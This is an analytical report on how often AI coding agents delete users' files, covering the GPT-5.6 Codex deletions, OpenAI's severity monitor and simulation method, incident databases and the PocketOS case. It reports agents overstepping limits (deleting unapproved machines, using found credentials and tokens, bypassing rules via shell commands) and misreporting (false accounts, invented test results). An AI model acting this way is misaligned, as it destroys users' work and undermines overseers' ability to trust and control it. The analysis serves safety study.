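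A person writing a shell script can make the same mistake, and so can other models. A Claude model destroyed Sebastien Guillemot's home directory by running a clean-up that also reused a variable name. Willison calls the July fault a Codex bug, while Sottiaux wrote that the model had made "an honest mistake". Whether the fault lay in Codex or in the model makes little difference to the error rate of an agent system.

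The explanation fits Shumer's case well and may fit Kudish's. It doesn't fit Lemos's, because his loss came from running tests against the wrong database.

It is also unclear how much the sandbox would have helped. Vaughan writes that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode, with no sandbox or approval setting, but three cases are too few to show statistically that the sandbox makes a difference. If 70% of Sol's coding sessions ran with full access, there would be about a one-in-three chance (0.7³ = 0.34) that all three deletions happened in that mode even if the sandbox made no difference. How a sandbox works is better evidence, since one that confines an agent to its project folder would stop it from deleting a home directory.

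Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes the rest of Sottiaux's statement. He wrote that such deletions happen "extremely rarely" but that OpenAI didn't want them even in full-access mode. He said OpenAI would change the standing instructions that Codex gives the model, steer more users towards safer permission settings and add safeguards to the surrounding software. He also promised a detailed postmortem, which The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* expected within days.

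OpenAI fixed the problem in August. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an anonymous summary, OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletion commands and gave the model further safety training. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported the patch on 20 August. Neither Sottiaux's July statement nor the Daily News summary gives the number of affected users or sessions, and "a handful" refers only to the reports that OpenAI looked into.

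The fix addresses only one of the ways an agent can delete a home directory. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes another. On 4 August, a Windows user asked Codex to audit its old session files. One of these files contained Codex's own safety instructions, which included a destructive command, presumably as an example of what to avoid. The command shell ran the file as a program, which deleted the user's home directory. An instruction to leave HOME alone might not have prevented this.

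### Severity level 3

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how often the model misbehaved in coding work inside the company. An automated monitor looks for misaligned behaviour, mainly by reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it acts). It gives each case a severity level from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI's examples are deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring systems, disguising actions to get around security controls and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has not seen Sol take any such actions, and only artificial tests have triggered that level.

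One case from the monitor resembles the July reports. A user had approved the deletion of virtual machines (computers simulated in software) 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone. In another case, without the user's authorization, Sol searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to a different machine to restart a job.

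These levels don't measure the size of the loss, which is what "severity" has meant so far. An agent that turns off a monitoring system for a minute may reach level 3 without destroying anything. An accident that wipes a laptop might not count as misaligned if the agent's reasoning showed only a sincere attempt to delete a temporary folder. But OpenAI does count carelessness about destructive actions as misaligned, so the monitor might have flagged Shumer's case.

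OpenAI writes in the card that Sol takes level 3 actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and that the absolute rates remain low. The card gives the rates only in a chart. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, reads one of them as 0.25%, but that rate is for circumventing restrictions, not for deleting files. He also describes it as a share of coding tasks, while OpenAI's monitor judged only the final turn of each session, which is what the model did in response to the last message. A long task with many turns has many more chances for an error.

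The 0.25% figure comes from a monitor, which can miss cases and raise false alarms, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Thezvi thinks 0.25% is a lower bound because users sometimes don't find out what happened, but the count didn't depend on users noticing.

Part of the increase from GPT-5.5 to Sol might also come from how the two models describe their plans. In a separate test, OpenAI found that Sol describes its planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 does, which makes destructive behaviour easier to detect from the reasoning alone. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't necessarily mean that Sol deletes more. Likewise, a higher count from any monitor that relies on the chain of thought may not mean more deletions.

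### How deployment simulation works

The level 3 rates come from a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. It estimates how a new model will behave in use by putting it into conversations that people have already had with an older one. For coding inside OpenAI, it works like this:

1. OpenAI takes recorded coding sessions, some with GPT-5.5 and some with an early version of Sol, and cuts each one off at some point.
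2. GPT-5.5 and Sol each continue from that same point.
3. A third model imitates the tools, because rerunning old commands could change real systems. It has the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and the original session.
4. The monitor classifies the final turn of each continuation.

Both models therefore start with the same tasks and the same instructions, which meets two of the first section's conditions for a fair comparison. Ordinary usage figures usually meet neither. In principle, engineers could continue from the same saved points, and their errors would provide a human baseline, but OpenAI reports no such test.

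The method can miss some errors because a model imitates the tools. When an agent tries to delete a temporary folder through HOME, the imitating model has to infer that HOME points to the real home directory at that moment. If it reports only that the temporary folder is gone, the monitor has only a normal clean-up to check. The simulation may therefore be better at finding bad decisions than mistakes about the state of a computer, the kind Sottiaux's explanation describes.

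OpenAI checked the realism of the coding simulation by showing a copy of Sol a real session and a simulated one and asking which was real. The copy chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. This is a good result for how alike the sessions look, but it doesn't show that deletions are equally common in both.

OpenAI ran a more direct check for ChatGPT conversations. It simulated GPT-5.5 on the model's own past traffic and compared the simulated rates of bad behaviour with the real ones. The error is the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller, so if the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a simulated rate of either 15 or 6.7 in 100,000 is an error of 1.5x. The median error was 1.2x across categories of disallowed content and 1.5x across categories of misaligned behaviour.

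Some of this error is unavoidable when events are rare. A footnote in the card gives a formula for how far apart the two rates could be by chance alone. If the behaviour turns up k₁ times in the real data and k₂ times in the simulation, and the true rates are equal, then nine times in ten the two estimates will be within a factor of

e^(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

| Events in each sample | Factor |
|---|---|
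| 3 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.3 |

With three deletions in each sample, chance alone could put even a perfect simulation off by a factor of almost four. OpenAI also found several errors in simulating misaligned behaviour that were too large to be due to chance.

Simulating a model's own past traffic is easier than predicting what happens after a release. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before releasing it, but later changed its method so much that it considered a fair comparison with the model's actual record infeasible. It cites its own research to support its claim that such forecasts, though imperfect, correlate highly with later behaviour. As with HEART, a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the absolute rates are right.

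OpenAI gives one comparison with later traffic for coding, from monitoring its employees' use of Sol. Level 3 behaviour rose about as much as the simulation had predicted. This is better evidence for the ratio between the two models' rates than for either rate, and it applies only to OpenAI's staff. They often use the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI suspects make Sol more persistent and more likely to overstep. OpenAI cautions against treating these results as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

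### The score for avoiding destructive actions

OpenAI also tests whether a model can do a task without overwriting a user's work. The testers put the user's changes and data where the model is likely to damage them. One score is the share of attempts in which the model leaves this work alone, and the other is the share in which it also completes the task.

| Model | Leaves the user's work alone | Also completes the task |
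|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

(Terra and Luna are smaller, cheaper models from the same family.)

Like an under-completion rate, the second score shows whether an agent avoided damage only by doing too little. When GPT-5.5 left the user's work alone, it completed the task 50% of the time (0.44/0.88), compared with 53% for Sol (0.44/0.83). Sol was therefore slightly better at completing the task and slightly worse at protecting the user's existing work, although both models had the same combined score of 0.44.

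OpenAI calls Sol's score of 0.83 "slightly below" GPT-5.5's 0.88, while thezvi thinks it is appreciably worse. Both descriptions fit, because the score fell by only 0.05 but the share of failures rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about 40%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts. A gap of 0.05 would be about one standard error with 100 attempts per model, and could easily be chance, but it would be more than three standard errors with 1,000.

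The score had been rising before Sol. bayesiansapien (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, personal notes on that model's April launch, records an improvement from 0.86 to 0.90. The July card lists GPT-5.5 at 0.88 instead. OpenAI says its figures for older models come from recent versions and may differ from those it published at launch. The 0.02 difference between the two cards is almost half the gap between GPT-5.5 and Sol.

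The conditions also changed. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be careful about overwriting, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting without those instructions, partly to make the models more autonomous. If GPT-5.5 kept its extra instructions in the July test, they may account for part of the difference in the table.

The series for Codex ends there. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a second card, dated 6 August, covers new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT and has no section on destructive actions. Codex kept the July versions, so this update was not the fix for the file deletions.

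As with PostgresAI's test, none of these scores is a deployment rate, because the testers set traps that most sessions don't contain. The rate in ordinary use would be roughly

rate per session = share of sessions with a comparable trap × failure rate when there is one

If one session in 1,000 contains a comparable trap, Sol would fail in 1.7 of every 10,000 sessions, and if one in 100 does, it would fail in 17. The test measures only how often Sol fails when it meets a trap, and real traps may be easier to avoid than ones designed to catch the model. The relative increase of 40% is more useful, but it would apply to ordinary use only if Sol's users ran into the same kinds of trap as GPT-5.5's.

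In a related test, OpenAI measured how often a model asks for confirmation when its instructions require it to. On general risky actions, Sol scored 0.93 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.94. Thezvi remarks that an employee who checked only 93% of the time wouldn't inspire confidence. That is a human baseline of a sort, but it is based on what an employer would like. Nobody seems to have measured how often employees check, and someone who has approved the same step fifty times may well skip the next check.

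### From a rate to a number of deletions

A low error rate can still produce many errors when a model is widely used. The first rate in the table is thezvi's reading of the chart, and the two lower rates are invented. The table assumes that turns are independent.

| Errors per turn | Expected errors in 1 million turns | Chance of at least one in 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 (circumventing restrictions) | 2,500 | 92% |
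| 1 in 10,000 (invented) | 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (invented) | 1 | 0.1% |

If a session has ten turns, one million turns make 100,000 sessions, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 turns becomes about 1 in 1,000 sessions. This assumes that the final turns OpenAI judged are typical of the rest, which they may not be, since agents tend to clean up at the end of a job, as in Kudish's case. If copies of an agent share faults, their errors would come in clusters, but the expected number of errors would be the same.

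It is tempting to go one step further and compare the result with people. Suppose that an agent completes ten turns an hour. At 1 error in 10,000 turns, it would make 100 errors per 100,000 hours, between about 18 and 330 times the range of 0.3 to 5.5 accidental deletions estimated from the surveys of people. At 1 in 1,000,000, it would make one error per 100,000 hours, which is within the human range. So the conclusion depends entirely on the rate one assumes. Even a reliable level 3 rate from OpenAI would not settle the matter, because the two sides of the comparison would differ in several ways:

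- Level 3 includes leaked credentials and disabled monitoring as well as deletions. The surveys count only deletions, many of them trivial.
- Level 3 depends on what a user would object to. The lower survey estimate depends on what people remember as a loss.
- The agent's sessions took place at an AI company, often with powerful permissions. The people in the surveys were mostly ordinary computer users, who couldn't have deleted a production database if they had tried.
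- A monitor read every final turn of the agent's work, while people reported on themselves.

A matched comparison would count only deletions, record how much data the user recovered, and include only agent sessions with full access and no sandbox. The human baseline would be engineers with administrator rights on similar machines, with the same backups and nobody reviewing their commands.

Level 3 might also have a human equivalent. Researchers could ask engineers how often a colleague did something at work that the engineers hadn't anticipated and strongly objected to. Most people who have shared a server could probably name an example, but none of the surveys of data loss included this question.

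### Were the deletions "extremely rare"?

Sottiaux's claim may well be true. Sol was in heavy use, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described its growth on 14 July as "insane". A handful of deletions in millions of sessions would be a very low rate. But OpenAI did not say how many sessions there were, and it investigated only the deletions it heard about.

The deletion rate also depends on which sessions are counted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were five known deletions in one million sessions in the first week, or 1 in 200,000. If all five happened among the 2% of sessions that ran with full access and no protection, the rate for those sessions was 5 in 20,000, or 1 in 4,000. If OpenAI also learned of only one deletion in twenty, there were really 100, and the rate was 1 in 200. "Extremely rarely" could describe the first rate, but a developer who works in full-access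 mode every day would face the last.

The same applies to people. The rate for an agent with access to a database should be compared with the rate among employees who also have that access.

OpenAI could probably calculate a better figure. It could report how many Codex sessions ran in each permission mode, and in how many of those the agent ran a deletion command on a home directory. Until it does, "extremely rarely" is the opinion of someone who has seen data that outsiders haven't, and who also has a product to defend.

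### Were they "predicted and shipped"?

Critics read the system card as proof that OpenAI knew what would happen. According to nocode.tech, OpenAI classified the behaviour as severity level 3, gave unapproved deletion as an example and shipped the model anyway. In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Vaughan writes that the card predicted the deletions.

OpenAI wrote in the card that Sol tends to assume an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it, that it can be careless with destructive actions, and that it occasionally deletes important data. The case of the three virtual machines is close to what Kudish described. Thezvi had already reviewed an early version of the card before the general release and concluded that Sol's willingness to override restrictions was a practical worry.

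But the card's warnings were mostly about unrequested actions. If Sottiaux is right, the most common cause of the July deletions was a mistake in which the model deleted a different directory from the one it was trying to delete. A close reader of the card might have expected a case like Kudish's or Lemos's, but not an error involving HOME. The overwriting test didn't predict it either, since it measures whether a model damages a user's existing work during a task.

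The two kinds of error are connected, though, because each unrequested clean-up gives an agent another chance to get a path wrong. The tendency to take unrequested actions, which OpenAI measured, could therefore have raised the number of HOME accidents without being their direct cause.

It is also easy to predict that any widely used agent will cause some deletions. If each session has a one-in-a-million chance of a deletion, the probability of at least one deletion across five million sessions is above 99%. Some deletions would have been just as predictable with GPT-5.5, and they are with any large group of people who have administrator rights. OpenAI and its critics could therefore both be right about the facts, since a deletion can be extremely rare in each session and still be almost certain to happen to somebody.

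It would be more useful for the critics to ask whether Sol deleted more than GPT-5.5, the model it replaced, under the same permissions. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol took more level 3 actions and had a lower avoidance score, which suggests that it did. The public reports add little evidence, because usage was growing quickly and would have produced more complaints even if the rate of deletions had stayed constant. Suppose that the two models had been used equally, and that five reports involved Sol and one involved GPT-5.5. If their true rates were the same, Sol would still account for at least five of the six reports about 11% of the time.

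OpenAI had dropped the extra cautious prompting it used with earlier models, and within days of the deletions it was changing Codex's standing instructions again, though to fix a different fault. It had also advised users to supervise Sol on long coding tasks. Thezvi objects that people increasingly don't supervise their agents, and that the point of using agents is not having to. In Ultra mode, sub-agents work in parallel, so a user probably could not have read each command before it ran. Shumer stopped his agent by hand, but most of the files were already gone.

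## Collections of public incident reports, and how reports are selected

The July deletions became public because the people who lost data wrote about them. Other developers have posted similar reports on social media, in product forums and in bug trackers, and several groups now collect them. These collections describe agent errors in far more detail than the surveys of data loss describe human errors. But they don't record how much work agents did in total, and they include only errors that somebody made public.

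### 290 reports of agents misusing files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports from 2024 to 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking for approval.) They found 205 of the reports on GitHub (where many software projects keep a public list of faults), 31 on social media, 25 in product forums, 18 in blog posts and 11 in the US government's database of security flaws.

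They excluded cases in which the agent correctly carried out a destructive action the user had requested, and kept only the earliest report of each event. They then sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed damage, 49 exploits (demonstrated attacks), and 83 weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated effect). They recorded what happened in the 207 incidents and exploits as far as the reports allowed. Each percentage below excludes reports that lack the relevant information.

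| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote to files wrongly 44%; deleted data 39%; leaked secrets 17% |
| How did it react? | Carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68%; recognised the damage and apologised 21%; gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | At once 83%; later 10%; the attack was designed to be invisible 8% |
| Could the user undo it? | Easily 31%; with effort 29%; only partly 17%; not at all 23% |

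Many of the wrong writes were also destructive actions, because the agents emptied files or replaced real content with made-up data. The false accounts included invented test results and recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, but a user's report can show only that the account was false.

The agent's reaction probably affects whether anyone writes a report. Users have little reason to complain when an agent admits an error and restores the file, which makes 68% too high as an estimate for all errors. But when the agent carries on and the user never notices, the error goes unreported, which makes the estimate too low. We can't tell which effect is larger. The figure of 83% for users who noticed at once must be too high, because people who never notice damage don't report it.

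People are also more likely to report a loss they can't reverse. In 40% of these reports, the user could not fully undo the damage, whereas Tang and colleagues found irreversible damage in fewer than 10% of the episodes in their session logs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because those episodes include every kind of objection to an agent's work, but selective reporting would produce a difference in this direction.

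Ranking products by these reports would also be a mistake. Claude Code accounts for 97 of them, Codex for 61 and Cursor for 37, but the counts depend on how many people use each product and where they complain. A company whose users report faults on GitHub will look worse than one whose users write to a private help desk.

### Databases that collect news stories

The AI Incident Database accepts reports of real-world harms and near harms caused by AI systems, and has an entry on Matt Shumer's lost files. Anyone can submit a case, and editors review it before publication, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). A similar database, AIAAIC, also accepts controversies. Both rely mainly on news and trade media, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out, so they rarely include errors that no journalist has covered.

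In May 2024 the AI Incident Database contained 657 incidents and AIAAIC contained 905. By 17 June 2026 they contained 1,505 and 2,249 (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026). Both collections more than doubled in about two years, but the use of AI, the number of journalists writing about it or the number of volunteers submitting cases may have more than doubled too.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about the same event and labels each group an incident or a hazard. In its entry on the July deletions, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, both the summary and the reason for the label are AI-generated. The reason relies on what "the article explicitly states" and refers to "entire operational databases", although the three best-known reports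 include only one lost database. The label therefore shows that a news article described an incident, but adds no independent evidence that the incident happened as described.

A raw count of matches can be much higher than the number of events. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

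Companies that sell security or backup products also publish lists of agent failures. These lists are useful for finding the original reports, but the companies benefit from making them long. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), whose employer sells security products for agents, compiled one of the more careful lists, *The Agent Incident Registry*. It has 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. Kumar and colleagues warn that a quotation proves only that somebody made a claim, and that the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates.

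The results also depend on who publishes the reports. Among 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved harm to a real party, and most of the rest were demonstrations or vulnerabilities. Excluding one prolific security researcher's site raises the share involving harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The share rises because the smaller sets contain proportionally fewer demonstrations, not because the agents in them are more dangerous.

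### Sutter's poll of developers

Polls can reach people who never publish a report. In *Poll*, an April 2026 post on his blog about the C++ programming language, Sutter (2026) invited readers to vote anonymously on whether they had seen an AI agent do harm. His examples of harm included escaping a sandbox, acting after being told not to, deleting production data and writing very insecure code. Voters could count harm they had seen themselves or heard about directly from someone who had seen it.

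Anonymity helps because developers can vote without embarrassing their employers. But anyone could take part, and people with an incident to report are more likely to vote. A viral account that week of an agent destroying a company's production data (the PocketOS case) prompted Sutter's poll, and many of his readers had probably just seen it.

Including second-hand cases has a larger effect. Suppose that each year an agent deletes production data for 1 developer in 100, and that each developer has 30 others who would tell them if it happened. The chance that a developer knows of at least one case that year, counting their own, is 1 − 0.99^31, or about 27%. On a team of 20, one deletion can produce 20 yes votes.

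The poll can therefore show that voters are familiar with a kind of harm, but not how often it happens. It also has no human baseline. Asking the same voters whether they had seen a colleague delete production data would have helped, because they would have had the same chance of hearing about each kind of case.

### How reporting changes the comparison

The number of errors that become public depends on the error rate, the exposure and the reporting probability:

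public errors = error rate × exposure × reporting probability

Mengesha and colleagues separate the same three factors when they interpret incident counts. Dividing the formula for agents by the formula for people gives

ratio of reported counts = true rate ratio × exposure ratio × ratio of reporting probabilities

Here is a hypothetical in which agents and people do the same amount of work and make errors equally often.

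| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 million | 100 million |
| Errors per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Errors | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that an error becomes public | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Public errors | 100 | 1 |

Agents have 100 times as many publicly reported errors as people. If agents made a tenth as many errors per task, they would still have ten times as many reported errors as people. We can conclude from the hundredfold difference that agents make errors more often only if we know that the agent-to-person ratio of exposure, multiplied by the agent-to-person ratio of reporting probability, is less than 100.

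These probabilities are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. A vendor could estimate the one for agents by picking a random sample of confirmed deletions from its logs and checking how many appear in any public source. An employer could do the same for deletions by its staff. (Researchers who compare driverless cars with human drivers have a related problem, because drivers don't report every crash.)

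The ratio is probably very high in the sources that Zhong and colleagues used. When an agent deletes a directory, the developer using it can report this on GitHub, where the company that makes the agent may fix the fault. Developers have no similar place to report a colleague for the same mistake.

The number of public reports also depends on how much an agent is used. If an agent makes one error per million sessions and people run ten million sessions a day, it will make about ten errors a day. If 1 in 100 becomes public, there will be a new story about every ten days. The agent could still be more reliable than the people it replaced, even if every story is true.

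Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing one period with another. If errors are equally likely to be reported in both periods, the change in public errors reflects only the error rate and the exposure. Their chatbot study used company figures and usage surveys instead of incident counts. They estimated that harmful conversations in the US rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share of these conversations therefore fell by more than 40%. The estimates rest on strong assumptions, including that OpenAI's figures apply to other companies' chatbots.

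The probability that a deletion by an agent gets reported is unlikely to stay constant. News outlets may stop covering agents that wipe company databases once there have been dozens of cases. A viral story can also raise the probability for a few weeks by prompting people with similar losses to come forward.

### Which errors become public

Severity is the most obvious influence on which errors get reported, and differences in reporting rates can greatly change the mix of cases. Suppose agents make 1,000 errors, of which 990 are minor and 10 destroy something important. If 1 in 1,000 minor errors and half of the serious ones become public, there will be about one report of a minor error and five of serious ones. Serious errors would then be 1% of all errors but more than 80% of the reports.

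How widely an incident becomes known also depends on the size of the victim's audience. Millions of people saw Shumer's post, but a student who had the same loss on a laptop might only have posted a question on a forum.

Agents also write unusually quotable accounts of their errors. After one deletion in the collection by Zhong and colleagues, the agent wrote, "I am absolutely devastated. I cannot express how sorry I am". Sutter linked to a viral post whose headline was about the agent's written confession. People apologise for deleting databases too, but usually in a private message to a manager. An apology makes an error easier to share but is not evidence of how common such errors are.

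### Errors by agents that stay hidden

Public reports must undercount agent errors, perhaps by a lot, and some kinds of error may be less likely to be reported when an agent makes them than when a person does.

Users may not notice some of the damage agents do. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that erased a file and then claimed that "No problems occurred". In other reports, agents deleted files with shell commands that left no record in the software's own history, and then denied knowledge of them. A user who trusts the agent's summary may blame a missing file on something else, or not notice the loss for months. A person who deletes the wrong folder may also keep quiet, as many workers in the Veritas survey said they had, but often knows about the mistake.

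Companies also have reasons not to disclose incidents. A firm that has told investors or customers how much work its agents do may not want to announce that one of them wiped a server. Contracts also often forbid staff to discuss a customer's data. Amazon's outages became public through anonymous sources. Reporting laws do little to change this. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU requires certain companies to report serious AI incidents to the authorities but doesn't require the reports to be published, and that California's law covers only a few developers and very serious events. Neither law would usually cover the loss of a production database.

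For individual developers, the bias probably makes agents look worse than people, because posting about an agent's error is easy and does the victim little harm. Inside companies, the bias could make either look worse. GitLab published a long account of its engineer's mistake, but a company might be less open about an agent it had given too much access.

### Estimating the missing cases with capture-recapture

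Biologists have a method for counting fish they can't see. They catch n1 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch n2 fish and find that m of them have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, the marked share of it should be about the same as the marked share of the lake:

m / n2 ≈ n1 / N

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

N is the estimated number of fish in the lake. Health researchers use this method, called capture-recapture, with two lists of patients instead of two catches. For example, *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites work that used US Medicare data to estimate how many cases a cancer registry had missed.

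It is tempting to try this on incident databases. Wang and colleagues looked at incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with six in both. They report the overlap to show that neither database is sufficient alone, and don't estimate a total. The formula gives

N ≈ 20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53

The two databases contain 30 different incidents between them, so about 23 appear to be missing from both. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on an overlap of only six incidents. By the Poisson table in the first section, six observed events are compatible with an expected count between 2.20 and 13.06, so N could be anywhere from the 30 already known to about 145.

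The main problem, which a wider interval would not fix, is that the formula assumes the two lists are independent, meaning that an incident in one list is no more likely than any other incident to be in the second. Widely reported incidents break this assumption because they will probably get into both databases, and incidents that nobody reports are missing from both.

Suppose agents make 1,000 errors, of which 20 go viral. Each database lists a viral error with probability 0.9 and any other error with probability 0.01. Each will then have about 28 incidents (18 viral and 10 others), and about 16 will be in both, nearly all of them viral. The formula gives 28 × 28 / 16, or 49, which is much closer to the number of viral errors than to the true total of 1,000.

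Missed matches can push the estimate the other way, because each one makes m too small and N too large. In a broader search of the same databases, Wang and colleagues retrieved 979 records and removed 29 duplicates, which left 641 from AIAAIC and 309 from the AI Incident Database. With an overlap of 29, the formula gives more than 7,000 incidents. That is over seven times the number found, whereas the estimate for titles with "agent" was less than twice the number found. The databases may really overlap less on the broader set, or some pairs may have gone unnoticed because their titles and descriptions differed.

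One list may also contain reports copied from another. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accidents, dropped a plan to use capture-recapture with two well-known accident archives because it already included both, so the overlap would have reflected its own copying. The paper adds that modelling the dependence would not fix this. *The Agent Incident Registry* would have the same limitation if used as a second list, because Kumar and colleagues searched existing incident databases to build it.

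Capture-recapture would work better inside one company, with two lists made in unrelated ways. One could come from requests to restore deleted files and the other from interviews with a random sample of staff. Even then, the method would miss errors that could not have appeared on either list, such as deletions nobody noticed.

### What incident reports are good for

A single well-documented report can prove that a failure is possible, however the report was selected. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which a rule covered an agent's built-in tools but not its shell commands. An agent that the rule stopped from deleting a file with the built-in tool could still delete it with `rm`. In another case, a Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Developers can fix such gaps without knowing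 how common they are.

Reports also reveal types of failure that designers might not think to test for. One agent copied files from a folder synchronised with Apple's iCloud, but many of the local files it copied were empty placeholders for documents stored online. It then removed the originals, destroying 110 legal documents.

Kumar and colleagues used their registry to check a published set of 1,054 agent tests in this way. In every test, an attacker had planted instructions in something the agent read. But 92 of the registry's records describe failures with no attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. The tests don't cover such failures, which could include an agent deleting its user's files while trying to help.

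Zhong and colleagues also used what they had learned to write 11 small test tasks in which a routine command, such as checking code for errors, secretly destroyed files. Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and asked the user before going ahead in the other. The researchers then gave Claude Code a file system they had designed, which lists the changes after each command and holds them back until the user accepts them. With this file system, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks, and the user could still have rejected the changes in the other three. An unexpected deletion was easy to spot because the projects had at most 41 lines of code, but a list of changed files and a working undo seem to help far more than the bare warnings in the test by Dokme and colleagues.

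Confirmed reports give a lower bound on the number of errors. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) started with 16,586 GitHub issues and confirmed 547 safety problems with coding agents, or 3.3%. That figure is a share of complaints, not an error rate. Adding the 547 to the 158 incidents that Zhong and colleagues confirmed could count some cases twice, because both groups searched GitHub.

The true number could be much higher than any such bound. If 1 in 100 errors became public, the 158 incidents would represent about 15,800 errors, and if 1 in 10,000 did, about 1.6 million. In a study of chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were 2.4 million harmful conversations, and they found two matching cases for 2024 in the AI Incident Database. Few of those conversations led to an event that a newspaper would report, and most file deletions don't lead to one either.

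## The PocketOS database deletion and the statistics of rare, severe losses

The deletion that prompted Sutter's poll happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X on 25 April 2026, the day after it happened. By his account, it went like this:

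1. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service used for testing.
2. A login credential didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. The agent searched for an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete production volumes.
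4. The agent sent one delete command. Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation, and nine seconds later the production database and its backups were gone.

When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. This explanation fits the events, though it was written afterwards and isn't a record of what the model was computing at the time. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it also deleted the wrong target.

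### From "lost" to "recovered"

The apparent size of the loss changed a great deal over one weekend.

| Day | What PocketOS could recover |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | Apparently nothing newer than a three-month-old backup |
| Saturday 25 April | The old backup, plus bookings that Crane and his customers pieced together from payment records, calendars and emails |
| Sunday 26 April | The deleted data, which Railway restored |

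Crane wrote his post on the Saturday, when car rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. The post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Tom's Hardware later reported that the data was back, "apparently in full" (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

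Some accounts still describe the loss as it appeared on the Saturday, before the company got its data back. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, calls the months since the old backup a "permanent loss". The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) refers to "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage, but 30 hours was only the time between the deletion and Crane's post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* mentions the recovery. A severity estimate based on the first two accounts would wrongly count three months of data as lost.

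Severity should therefore be scored after recovery, at a fixed time such as 30 days after the error. The score should list permanent data loss, hours of disruption and hours of repair work separately, because PocketOS permanently lost little or no data but had a good deal of disruption and repair work. The same rule has to apply to errors made by people. GitLab's figure of six hours of lost data comes from a postmortem written after the site was running again, so comparing it with Crane's figure of three months would set a final loss against a provisional one.

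Crane and Railway's chief executive both told Leib that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men getting in touch, about two days after the deletion, so most of the delay was probably not technical. A customer whose post nobody read might have waited longer.

### How the infrastructure enlarged the error

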